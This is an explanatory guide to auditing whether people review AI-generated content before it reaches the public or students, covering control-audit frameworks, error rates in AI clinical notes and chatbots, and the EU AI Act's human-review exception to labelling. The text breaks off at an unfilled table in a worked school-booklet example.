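# Auditing who reviews AI-generated content before it reaches the public or students

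## How AI-assisted content is produced and what an audit examines

AI-assisted content is text, images or other material that an AI system produces and an organisation publishes as its own. Schools make worksheets this way, publishers make articles, and public bodies make guidance pages. Usually, the AI system generates the material, a person reviews it, and the organisation publishes it. An audit mostly examines the review, which is the easiest step to skip because an unchecked page can look exactly like a checked one.

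The Associated Press has published automated stories about company earnings since 2014, before today's generative models existed. Programs of that generation inserted figures into templates that people had written, so most possible errors were in the data or the template. A generative model composes the sentences itself and can add claims that appear in no source, so the human reviewer has many more possible errors to catch.

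### Who does what

A school district might need a two-page handout on volcanoes for twelve-year-olds. A curriculum officer types a request into an AI system and gets back text, a cross-section diagram and a short reading list. This output, before anyone has checked or changed it, is the draft. A science teacher checks the draft against a textbook, corrects the date of an eruption and removes a book that does not exist from the reading list. The head of curriculum records that the handout may be published, and the district posts it on its website, where pupils read it.

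The AI system and the officer who instructs it are together the drafter. The teacher is the reviewer. For an audit, a reviewer is a person who checks the substance of a draft and can change or reject it, though a law may define the role differently. A colleague who only corrects punctuation is not a reviewer, and neither is someone who notices the wrong date but has no power to hold the handout back. The head of curriculum gives the sign-off, which is the recorded decision to release an item. The district is the publisher and holds editorial responsibility, the ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the item. The pupils are the readers and are the least likely to notice a wrong date.

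In a small organisation, one person may draft, review and sign off on content. That can work, but the records then look the same whether that person read the draft carefully or approved it without checking.

"Pre-deployment review" can mean checking a new workflow before it goes live, when an organisation tries the AI system on sample tasks and decides whether to adopt it. It can also mean that a reviewer checks each item before release, for as long as the workflow runs. The district might try the system on twenty old handouts in August and still need a teacher to read every new one from September. Good results from the August trial would not be evidence that anyone was reading drafts the following March.

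Ontario's use of AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note, involved both a check before the systems went live and a doctor's review of each note. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the province's procurement agency gave every bidding vendor the same two simulated recordings and had medical professionals evaluate the resulting notes. All 20 vendors it approved had submitted notes with inaccuracies. Nine of the 20 systems added made-up information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. The evaluators found these errors, but accuracy made up only 4% of the maximum score and had no pass mark, so a vendor could score zero on it and still win approval. Catching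 errors therefore depended almost entirely on the doctor reading each note.

### The three questions

Financial auditors have faced this problem for a long time. A manager is supposed to check every payment; does she? They call such a check a control, and they break the question of whether it works into parts. Two American rulebooks set out the parts clearly: GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which the Government Accountability Office writes for federal agencies, and PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board writes for the auditors of listed companies. Their authors had money and management in mind rather than worksheets, but the logic carries over well enough. For content review it comes to this:

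1. Does a review step exist?
2. Could it catch the errors that matter?
3. Did it do so in practice?

To judge whether a control exists, GAO asks whether the organisation has put it into operation. For the district, that means finding someone whose job is to check handouts on each route by which they reach pupils. An auditor maps the routes using documents, interviews and walkthroughs, and looks especially for any that bypass the reviewer, such as a teacher's own class page.

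Auditors examine a review step's design to determine whether it *could* work. GAO treats a design as deficient if the control would miss its objective even when everyone operates it exactly as intended. A teacher who has four minutes per handout and no textbook to consult can follow the procedure exactly and still miss the error in the eruption date. PCAOB adds that the person performing the control needs the authority and competence to do the job, so a district that asks a reviewer who speaks no Spanish to check a Spanish translation has a design problem, however diligent the reviewer is.

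What happens in practice is harder to establish. GAO tells managers to determine whether people applied the control at the relevant times, how consistently they applied it, who applied it, and whether they did so as designed. For content, two numbers measure much of this. Coverage is the share of released items that a reviewer examined, and the detection rate is the share of errors in reviewed drafts that the reviewer finds. Both need to be high. Suppose errors are spread evenly across a set of handouts, and a reviewer examines half the handouts and finds 90% of the errors in them. Then 55% of all the errors are still undetected at release.

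The questions also have a natural order, since a control that is missing or badly designed can't operate effectively. An auditor who finds no reviewer can stop there. Under the PCAOB's standard, it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it is working. The standard also accepts that an effective control may sometimes fail, so a single error in a published handout proves little by itself.

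A written policy alone is not enough to answer any of the three questions, because it only states what the organisation expects to happen. OntarioMD, a body that helps Ontario's doctors use digital tools, issued guidelines on manually reviewing the scribes' notes. When the audit came out, ministry spokespeople pointed to manual review as the safeguard and, as Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes* recounts, added that they had no reports of patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 physicians using the tools. But the Auditor General of Ontario found that nobody required doctors to confirm, through a sign-off feature in the software, that they had verified a note, so there was no built-in record of whether they followed the guidelines. The lack of harm reports is also weak evidence that the tools are safe, because somebody has to notice that a note is wrong before they can report the harm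 it did, and it is unclear whether anybody does.

The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that vendors build in such a confirmation. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, reports that the government said it had already acted on some of the audit's recommendations. A confirmation box would help an auditor estimate coverage, up to a point, but not the detection rate, because doctors can tick it whether or not they have read the text.

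Asking people whether they review content isn't sufficient evidence either. The PCAOB ranks inquiry as the weakest of four kinds of test, below observation, inspection of documents and re-performance, and holds that inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. In the district's case, re-performance would mean that a second teacher checks the same draft from scratch.

### What the reviewer is up against

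Whether a review step could work depends on the errors it has to catch. One kind is hallucination, the usual word for content that a model makes up. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put recorded and scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes. In one consultation the patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. None of the products had access to patient records, so a system with access might have avoided this error. The more general problem is that the product filled a gap with something specific instead of flagging it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* connects this problem to the way developers score models. Most scoreboards rank by accuracy, so a model that guesses looks better than one that answers "I don't know".

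Invented sources, like the non-existent book on the volcano reading list, are a form of the same problem. Experts can also let made-up material through. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points to hallucinations in court filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026.

Distorted facts are based on something real. A clinician in the scribe study prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded half that dose. Other distorted facts are outdated. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that on 15 September 2026 the chatbot DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

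AI tools can also leave out information. In another consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. Image generators can produce garbled pictures, such as a volcano diagram in which the label "magma chamber" is misspelt and its arrow points at the sky.

Reviewers have to check for these errors in different ways. Anyone who looks at the diagram will see the misspelling. The halved dose reads well, and only somebody with the recording or the transcript could know it was wrong. To find an omission, a reviewer has to start from the source and look for what the draft leaves out. Reviewers who read only the draft will therefore miss nearly all omissions, whatever the organization promises in its policy.

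### How often drafts go wrong

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors checked 450 AI-written clinical notes sentence by sentence. They marked 191 of the 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) as hallucinated. Of the 49,590 sentences in the consultation transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) held relevant information that the notes left out. Both figures are percentages of sentences, though they circulate as percentages of cases. They don't measure the share of patients, consultations or notes affected.

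The same counts look worse per note, at about two hallucinated sentences for every five notes and nearly four omitted sentences for every note. Asgari and colleagues classed 84 of the hallucinations and 286 of the omissions as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. That is roughly four major errors for every five notes, but they were very unevenly spread. The 450 notes came from 18 set-ups of 25 notes each, and changes to the instructions reduced major omissions from 61 in one set-up to none in a later one. The study tested only GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and the researchers were working on a product of this kind.

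In a much newer study, Fox and colleagues collected 565 notes that the three scribes produced from 142 consultations. They collected most of the notes in August 2026. One AI model listed thousands of possible errors. That model and a second one, from a different developer, then each tried to refute the more important ones, and a third model broke ties. At least one error survived in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6). The rate is 24.8% without invented identities and dates, which a linked patient record might have prevented. Of the surviving findings, 33.5% were wrong statements, 29.3% were additions and 23.1% were omissions; the rest were misplaced or hard to classify. These figures describe drafts, and the study didn't measure how many of the errors a signing doctor would catch.

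To check the 31% figure, two clinicians separately reviewed blind samples and upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12 of the errors put to them. They also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates mixed into those samples to be genuine errors. This may mean that the 31% is too low, or that clinicians tend to agree with a flag when asked to check it, and Fox and colleagues concede that their data can't separate the two explanations. The figure also depends heavily on the standard of proof. When Fox and colleagues re-reviewed a fifth of the notes and changed only the instruction to the reviewing model, the share of candidate errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of those notes were counted as containing an error, depending on the standard.

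AI drafts have no single error rate, so anyone quoting one should state the unit and the standard used. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The unit alone can change the rate considerably. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that 12.7% of its o3 model's claims were incorrect, while 22.0% of the model's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim.

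Much of this evidence comes from medicine, probably because checkers there can compare a draft with a recording. The rates won't apply directly to a handout on volcanoes, which has no recording to check against. Still, the rate of about three in ten drafts from current products, judged by a demanding standard, is a fair starting point for estimating how much work a reviewer of clinical notes has to do.

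### Testing the model, and spotting AI text

All of those figures come from tests of AI systems, which are easily mistaken for audits of review. For example, in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many answers were accurate, but others presented outdated information as current or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A larger test in 2025 had worse results. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters found at least one significant problem in 45% of more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news, according to Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time*.

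Results like these help an auditor judge the drafts a reviewer receives, and therefore whether the reviewer has enough time and the right reference material. The quality of what is published also depends on the review. A district with a mediocre model and a careful teacher may well publish handouts with fewer errors than a district with an excellent model and no reviewer.

Detecting whether a machine wrote a text is separate from auditing its review, and the audit can mostly omit it because the district already knows that it uses an AI system. If a teacher has corrected an AI-generated handout line by line, the handout has been reviewed, even if a detector flags it as machine-written. A handout that an employee wrote alone and that went online without anyone else reading it would fail the audit because nobody reviewed it, even though a detector would not flag it.

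## What the rules count as human review

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations to label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They may omit the label if the text went through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Regulators therefore had to define review, and their definition is useful to auditors even where the Act doesn't apply.

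The Act doesn't require anyone to review AI-generated text. An organisation can publish an AI-generated article about a vaccination campaign without anyone reading it first and still comply with Article 50(4), provided it labels the article. In the voluntary code that accompanies Article 50, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues describe the label as information about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness.

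A missing label is more useful to an auditor. An organisation that publishes an AI-drafted article on such a subject without a label is relying on the review exception, even if nobody there has thought about it. An auditor can therefore use a list of its unlabelled AI-drafted articles to identify which ones somebody should have reviewed.

### Which texts need a label

The duty falls on the deployer, the person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority and for more than personal purposes. If the school district with the volcano handout were in the EU, the deployer would be the district, not the curriculum officer who typed the request. A deployer outside the EU must also comply if it foresees that people in the EU will read the text.

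Article 50(4) covers a text only if the deployer publishes it to inform the public about a matter of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this condition. The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July 2026, but they apply only once formally adopted in all languages, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). By 5 November, the Commission's web page described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages. Even once adopted, the guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

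Under the European Commission's full guidelines, *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), a text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people could read it, whether or not they pay. Private correspondence and pages on a company's internal network don't count. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, justice, public health, the environment and consumer safety, and economic, scientific or cultural developments that people may want to debate.

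The Commission's examples show that the rule covers a wide range of text. An AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision and a weather service's AI-written storm warning on social media both need a label unless somebody reviewed them. The rule doesn't cover fantasy novels, product descriptions that make no claims about matters such as health or safety, or a chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see.

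Organisations don't have to go back and label texts they published before 2 August 2026, but the rule covers a text that an AI system wrote in July and they published in September.

### What the Commission accepts as review

In section 6.2.3 of the guidelines, which covers the exception, the European Commission defines human review as the "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The review must at least include checking the facts. The alternative to human review is editorial control, which means that a responsible editor, such as an editor-in-chief, controls the content in practice and has the authority to approve, alter or reject it on substantive grounds.

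Paragraph 135 lists what falls short:

- spell-checking, grammar correction and other purely formal checks
- automated review
- a cursory approval by someone who has not engaged with the substance
- the mere existence of an editorial policy

Under paragraph 136, if an AI system makes a substantive change to the text after sign-off, the exception no longer applies and the organisation has to treat the result as AI-generated. The paragraph covers only changes made by an AI system, so a web editor who shortens a passage by hand and accidentally reverses its meaning doesn't void the exception. An auditor would still count the result as an escaped error, meaning one still present at release.

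The Commission added three of these rules after the consultation draft it circulated in May (European Commission, 2026). That draft set no fact-checking minimum for human review, did not list automated review among the checks that fall short, and had no rule on changes after sign-off. An organisation that based its policy on the May draft should therefore recheck that policy. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, rules out superficial and formal checks but omits all three additions, so a publisher who reads only that page will get a looser definition.

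Editorial responsibility is a separate condition. Under paragraph 138, it means legal responsibility for both the review and the publication, and an individual, an editorial board or a publishing company can hold it. The organisation should make the holder's identity and contact details easy for the public to find, for instance in the legal information on its website or the colophon of a printed edition. An auditor can check this from outside the organisation in a few minutes, but will learn little about the review itself, since the holder may be a company with hundreds of employees and the reviewer's name need not appear anywhere.

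For an audit, a reviewer must be able to change or reject a draft. The Commission includes that power in editorial control but not in human review. On a literal reading, a teacher who checks every fact in a handout but can't stop its release could therefore satisfy the exception, as long as the district holds editorial responsibility. An auditor should still report this as a design flaw, because the district can ignore the teacher's corrections.

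The Commission gives examples that qualify for the exception:

- a newspaper article under the control of the editor-in-chief, with the publishing company legally responsible
- a research centre's blog after internal peer review
- a listed company's sustainability report after review by professionals in relevant functions, such as compliance
- a public safety warning that an official approved before release

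The last example should be read with paragraphs 134 and 135. An official who clicks "approve" without checking where the flood is expected has given cursory approval, which does not count as human review.

Its examples of texts that don't qualify are a website that posts AI articles on EU policy without any deliberate review, a self-published AI book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed, and AI articles that a second AI system edits before a human corrects the grammar. No human examines the substance in the last workflow, though it is probably tempting for a busy publisher because it includes two checks, one of them by a person.

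An organisation that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or, if it is a business, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for the previous financial year, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and for EU institutions it is €750,000. Under Article 50(4), the fines are for a missing or inadequate label, not for a mistake in the text. A competent reviewer who checks the facts but misses a wrong date has still reviewed the text, so the exception applies. Of the three audit questions, the Commission's definition covers whether a review took place and whether it was of a kind that could catch errors, but it sets no standard for how many errors the reviewer has to find.

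### What a signatory has to keep on file

An organisation that relies on the exception may have to show that it qualifies. The Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, offers a standard way to do this. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. Signing is voluntary. Authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, while organisations that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information. According to the European Commission, 219 organisations had signed the section for deployers by 18 November 2026, including news outlets, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors.

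Under Commitment 4 of the Code, which covers review, media companies already subject to editorial standards and media regulation can rely on their existing procedures. All other signatories commit to having a policy for review or editorial control before publication. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and an overview of the organisational measures and staff that the signatory devotes to review. Bontcheva and colleagues add that signatories do not have to document individual reviews, but may record more about the review if they wish.

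Earlier drafts of the Code asked for more evidence of review. According to Creatives Unite's *The EU is drafting rules to identify AI-generated content*, the first draft, of December 2025, required an organisation to record who held editorial responsibility, how it had reviewed the text, when it had approved it and which version was final. Without these records, the organisation had to label the text. The law firm Cooley, in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* (2025), read the draft as also requiring the logs to identify the human reviewer. By March 2026 the second draft, published by the European Commission (2026), had dropped the date and the version reference but still asked for "minimal documentation" showing that the texts had been reviewed. The final Code asks only for a policy. The Code's drafters thus spent six months reducing the evidence that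 a signatory must keep, but the Commission then made its definition of review stricter between May and July.

Suppose the school district signs the Code. In its policy, it names the head of curriculum as the person responsible and states that two science teachers each spend four hours a week checking AI-drafted material. It lists the contact details on its website. A regulator who compares this with Commitment 4 will find no problems. An auditor then picks one handout from October and asks who read it, which version they read and what they corrected, but the file doesn't contain this information. The auditor can't calculate coverage either, because nobody counted the handouts that the teachers examined.

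The overview of staff can be used to calculate the most time each item could have received. Two teachers with four hours a week each have 480 minutes between them. If the district releases 120 AI-drafted handouts a week, each gets four minutes at most, which is too little to check a two-page text against a textbook. An auditor can use this calculation to show that the staff couldn't have reviewed everything properly, but not to show that they reviewed anything, even if they had plenty of time.

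The missing version reference also makes it harder to detect changes made after sign-off. Under paragraph 136 of the guidelines, a substantive AI change after sign-off voids the exception. The obvious way to detect one is to compare the published text with the text the reviewer approved, but the Code doesn't require anyone to keep the approved text. Unless the organisation's software stores old versions, regulators and auditors have nothing to compare the published text with.

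Keeping so few records is also a risk for the organisation. Bontcheva and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authorities. If someone complains about an unlabelled article, the exception depends on whether a person reviewed that article, which a policy alone cannot prove. The district would have to rely on the teachers' memories. A log with the reviewer's name, the date and the approved version, roughly what the first draft demanded, would be much better evidence. Like the confirmation box proposed for Ontario's doctors, it would help with coverage but not with the detection rate.

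### The case for fewer records

The most developed argument for the lighter duty is about press freedom. The Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists made it in *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026), their response to the first draft. They argued that press law and press ethics already govern editorial control in both countries, and that someone already answers legally for what a newspaper prints. In their view, if a newspaper must also document each approval to keep an exception that the Act gives it, the state gains an indirect means of overseeing editorial decisions. The unions also feared that the requirement would undermine the exemptions for journalism in data protection law. They proposed that regulators presume editorial control wherever a media outlet meets the requirement of legal responsibility.

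The other argument is administrative burden. On its page of answers about the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the European Commission promises that the Code adds no requirements or administrative burdens to those in the Act. That matters to small organisations, and about half of the roughly 190 signatories at the end of July were small, recently founded companies. For a two-person agency that publishes thirty short texts a day, logging every one would be noticeable extra work.

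The press-freedom argument is persuasive for newspapers, which have sources to protect and good reasons to keep the state away from their drafts. It is much weaker for a school district, a bank or a ministry, yet the Code also excuses them from recording individual reviews. The argument also concerns records that the state demands, so it applies less to a log kept for a newspaper's own auditor, although an authority might still ask to see that log. Many publishing systems already store who approved a page and when, so recording reviews would add little work for the organisations that use them. For the rest, logging a random sample of items would be a reasonable compromise.

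*Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) points out that the exception rests on the assumption that human oversight resolves the concern about transparency, which readers may not share. Under the Code, a reader of an unlabelled article sees no evidence of review and has to trust that someone reviewed it.

### Hard cases

#### A booklet for enrolled pupils

The district gives an AI-drafted booklet on vaccination only to its own pupils, through a site that requires a login. Public health is a matter of public interest, so the question is whether the district has published the booklet. A class of 28 looks like the closed group that the Commission excludes. Nine thousand pupils across a district are harder to classify, because they are a large number of people and the Commission treats subscriber-only text as published. But anyone who pays can subscribe, whereas the enrolment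 list is fixed, so the booklet probably falls outside Article 50(4), though a court could disagree.

If the district puts the same booklet on its public website, the booklet needs either a label or a review. The volcano handout might need neither, even on the website, since basic geology is hardly a subject of public debate. Much ordinary classroom material therefore probably falls outside the rule. An auditor of a school can use the Commission's definition of review but can't assume that the law requires anyone to do one.

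#### An AI translation

The Commission lists an AI-supported translation of a human-written article among the texts that qualify for the exception, provided that a human has reviewed the translation; reviewing the original is not enough. The reviewer probably needs to read both languages. If an AI system translates an article on water safety into Polish, someone who knows only Polish can judge whether the sentences are fluent but can't tell that "do not drink" has become "drink".

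#### An AI-generated image

The review exception covers text only. Article 50(4) has a separate rule for deep fakes, which are AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A deployer must disclose a deep fake even if an expert has checked it carefully. Artistic and satirical works may carry a more discreet disclosure, and some law enforcement uses are exempt.

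A photorealistic picture of Etna erupting over a town would therefore probably need a label, even if a volcanologist had approved every detail. The European Commission counts scenes that could plausibly exist as deep fakes, and it asks deployers to consider whether children, who are easier to mislead, are likely to see the picture. A cartoon cross-section of a volcano is not a deep fake, so Article 50(4) requires neither a label nor a review. The diagram with the misspelt "magma chamber" could go out unlabelled and unchecked without breaching that rule, which is why an audit of school material has to include images.

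#### A summary changed after approval

A health official approves a two-page AI-drafted text on heatwaves. The website's software then generates a sixty-word summary for the top of the page, and the summary leaves out the warning for people who take certain medicines. The approval doesn't cover the summary, which is new AI text that no human has examined, so the agency has to label it or have someone review it. If an AI tool had only corrected a misspelt street name in the approved text, the change would presumably not be substantive, and the exception to labelling would still apply.

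The guidelines don't settle every case between these two, such as an AI tool that rewrites the approved text in simpler language for younger readers. Rewording can change the meaning, so the safe course is to send the new version back to the reviewer. An auditor should look for any software that acts on a text after sign-off, because the people running the review may not know it is there.

### Guidance for schools and a general standard

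Official guidance for schools can be much less specific about review. In its 2023 statement on generative AI, England's Department for Education made the person who produces a document and their organisation responsible for its quality and content, whatever tools they use. The statement doesn't specify whether a second person has to read the document, what they should check or what record they should leave, so a school could follow it fully and still have no separate reviewer.

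The Generative AI Profile, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2024, is a voluntary guide for organisations of any kind. It suggests reviewing and verifying the sources and citations in an AI system's output, both in tests before deployment and in monitoring afterwards. A teacher who did this would find the invented book on the volcano reading list but could miss the wrong eruption date, because finding that takes the broader fact-check that the Commission sets as its minimum.

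## Mapping who reviews: documents, interviews and walkthroughs

A review map is a table of every route by which an organisation's content reaches readers. For each step, it lists who checks what and what record the check leaves. An auditor can use the map to find out whether a review step exists and, for the most part, whether it could catch errors (financial auditors call this design effectiveness). The map gives much weaker evidence of whether people carry out the step as designed (operating effectiveness).

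The auditor works in this order:

1. List every route by which content reaches readers.
2. Pick released items from each route.
3. Trace each item back to its first draft and record what happened at every step.
4. Compare the written procedure, the staff's account and the records.
5. Mark the gaps and rank them by the harm they could do.

Mapping is also one of five stages in a well-known method for auditing AI systems. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed the method in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* for companies to audit their own AI products before launch. In scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for and which principles it should meet. In mapping, they review what is already in place and who is involved, without testing anything. They then collect the documents that the developers should have produced, test the product, and reflect on the results and plan repairs.

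Raji and colleagues wrote for engineers, so an auditor of content has to adapt their stages. They illustrated the method with two invented clients of an invented company, so the paper is not evidence that such audits find more problems than less formal ones.

### Listing the routes

When asked how content gets published, staff will probably describe the official route. An auditor can identify more routes by starting from where readers find the content, such as the website, printed material, newsletters, the learning platform and social media accounts. The auditor then asks the IT department who has permission to publish to each one. In the district with the volcano handout, the answer might include forty teachers with class pages, a communications officer and a design studio whose contract ended last year.

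Invoices help identify contractors, and licence agreements help identify syndicated material, which one organisation produces and many others publish. The auditor should also check software settings, because some programs publish without any person involved. For example, a learning platform might generate quiz questions whenever a teacher uploads a text.

An auditor can make a second list by starting from the AI tools. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), from COSO, a body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, applies a widely used American framework for internal control to these tools. COSO recommends an inventory of all current and planned uses of generative AI, with a named owner for each, and periodic scans or surveys to find "shadow AI", which staff use without approval. The auditor can compare this inventory with the list of routes. If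 the communications office uses a text generator but the map has no row for social media posts, the map is probably incomplete.

Most of COSO's examples come from finance and operations, but in one, an AI assistant drafted customer emails that occasionally included unpublished product plans. The remedy included stopping staff from sending such drafts without human review. Routine emails to parents are likewise a route for AI-generated text to reach the public, even though few people would call them publishing.

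Newspapers receive outside text by many routes. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 9.1% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, and a flag is only grounds for suspicion.

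The suspected cases still point to routes to publication that are easy to forget. Some were in an advice column syndicated to many websites. At three national newspapers, Pangram flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces but only 0.71% of news articles, and most writers with flagged opinion pieces were occasional contributors rather than staff. In one local article, Pangram flagged only a quotation, which the person quoted had probably generated with AI and given to the reporter. A review map therefore needs a row for text that outsiders supply, even when a staff member writes the rest of the article.

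### Tracing items back to the first draft

Financial auditors call the next step a walkthrough. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor follows a transaction from its origin to the company's financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff, and questions the staff at each important point. For content, it is better to work backwards from the released item, because an auditor who starts with the drafts in a teacher's review queue will never see a handout that skipped the queue. Starting with the district's website might turn up that handout.

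The auditor can also follow a few drafts that the reviewer rejected forward to see whether they were released anyway. If the reviewer hasn't rejected or changed anything in a year, the drafts may be excellent, or the reviewer may have no real power over them.

The auditor should choose items that the organisation released before anyone knew about the audit, since staff may take more care once they know. Each route needs at least one walkthrough, and a busy route needs more. If one handout in ten bypasses the reviewer, an auditor who traces ten handouts at random has about a 35% chance of missing the bypass. Tracing thirty reduces that chance to about 4%.

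At each step, the auditor records five things:

- who acted, by name rather than by department
- what they checked the draft against
- how long they had
- whether they could change or reject the draft
- what record remains

The value of a review depends heavily on what the reviewer checks the content against. For financial reporting, COSO distinguishes between a manager who approves an AI system's matching of accounts by looking only at its output and one who repeats the matching on all or some of the items. Only the second manager has evidence independent of the AI system. Likewise, a teacher who reads a handout without opening a textbook can catch only the errors she recognizes from what she already knows.

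To check whether the reviewer had enough time, the auditor can compare when the draft arrived with when the reviewer approved it. The review can't have taken longer than that interval. If a twelve-page draft arrived at 14:02 and the teacher approved it at 14:04, she did sign off on it, but she can't have checked the facts.

The auditor should avoid yes-or-no questions. Raji and colleagues give this advice about checklists, because such questions make it easy to tick boxes without thinking, and it applies equally to interviews. Almost any teacher will answer yes to "Do you check the facts?" If the auditor instead asks her to show how she checked the last handout, she has to open the textbook, find the notes or admit that she didn't have time to check. The PCAOB also recommends questions that go beyond the single item, such as what happens when the usual reviewer is ill.

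### Comparing the procedure, the staff's account and the records

The auditor now has up to three accounts of each step: what the written procedure requires, what the staff say they do and what the records contain. If all three agree, the review step probably exists, but disagreements can mean different things.

Sometimes the staff and the records agree with each other but not with the written procedure. The procedure may be out of date, and the informal arrangement may be better. If a chemistry teacher has taken over reviewing the chemistry handouts from a biologist, the district should update the procedure and keep the arrangement. It is more serious when staff describe a careful review and the records contradict them, for instance because the named reviewer never opened the file.

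Often there is no record of a review, but it may still have happened, so the auditor should look for other traces, such as emails or a printout with handwritten corrections. The PCAOB accepts that small companies have less formal documentation and that interviews can be enough when combined with observation, informal documents or a repeat of the check. Raji and colleagues suggest that auditors sometimes have the team write missing documents afterwards. This helps describe how a process works, but a review log that someone reconstructs in November for a handout from March is only evidence of what that person remembers.

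Public statements about review need the same comparison. Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article, *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit*, ends with a note that journalists used generative AI as a research tool and that an editor verified the accuracy of the information before publication. This is more than most readers are told, but an auditor inside the magazine would still have to ask which editor checked the article, against what, and where the corrections are.

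According to COSO, records should show what someone evaluated, who approved it and when it changed, without being so extensive that they cancel out the time the AI saves.

It also matters who makes the comparison. Internal auditors can see files and question people that an outsider can't reach, but they share an interest with the organisation they audit, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge. At a minimum, the head of curriculum should not audit a process that includes her own sign-off. The district could ask someone from its finance department or a neighbouring district to do it.

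### Gaps that a map can show

Most of the problems that appear on a map are of five kinds:

- **No reviewer.** Nobody checks the substance of the content on this route, so the route is a bypass.
- **Assumed review.** Each party believes that another one checked the content.
- **Self-approval.** The person who produced the draft also approves it.
- **Unsuitable reviewer.** The reviewer lacks the expertise, authority or time to do the job.
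- **Change after sign-off.** A person or a program alters the content after its approval, and nobody checks the new version.

Assumed review is hard to find with a single interview. The designer says the teacher checks the diagrams while the teacher says the designer does, and both answers sound satisfactory until the auditor compares them. Raji and colleagues, drawing on safety engineering, make the general point that decisions can combine to cause a failure even when each is sensible in its own limited context. This is the main reason to interview everyone along a route instead of only the manager.

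Self-approval breaks a rule that financial auditors call separation of duties. The employee who prepares a payment shouldn't also approve it, because nobody else would see a mistake or fraud. COSO applies the rule to generative AI by separating the people who configure an AI system from those who approve its output. In content work, the drafter and the reviewer should be different people. An officer who has spent an hour getting a good handout from an AI system probably wants it to be finished, and may not notice errors caused by a misunderstanding in their own request.

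A two-person office can't always separate these roles. The PCAOB lets smaller companies use alternative controls, but the auditor then has to evaluate whether they work. Two small schools could swap drafts, for example. Having a colleague read one item in five after publication may reveal a careless author, but it won't stop a particular error from reaching pupils.

Once the gaps are mapped, the organisation has to decide which to close first. Engineers use a method called failure modes and effects analysis, in which they examine how each step of a design could fail and what would happen if it did, then address the worst failures first. Raji and colleagues start this analysis during mapping, and later rank each risk by how likely and how severe it is. COSO also considers how fast the harm could spread and how hard the error would be to detect. By these criteria, a hurried review of instructions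 for a chemistry experiment usually matters more than an unreviewed lunch menu, unless the menu lists allergens.

### An example: a 200-page science booklet

Suppose the school district publishes a 200-page science booklet for twelve-year-olds, along with an answer sheet, a Spanish edition and an online quiz. Under its written procedure, a science teacher checks the booklet before release, and the district gives her six hours to do it. That is 108 seconds a page. If a page has 300 words and she reads 240 words a minute, reading it takes 75 seconds, which leaves 33 seconds to check the facts.

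The auditor traces the published material back to its drafts and draws the following map. The first three rows together account for the 200 pages.

| Route | Who drafts | Who checks, and against what | Time for the check | Can the checker reject it? | Record | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
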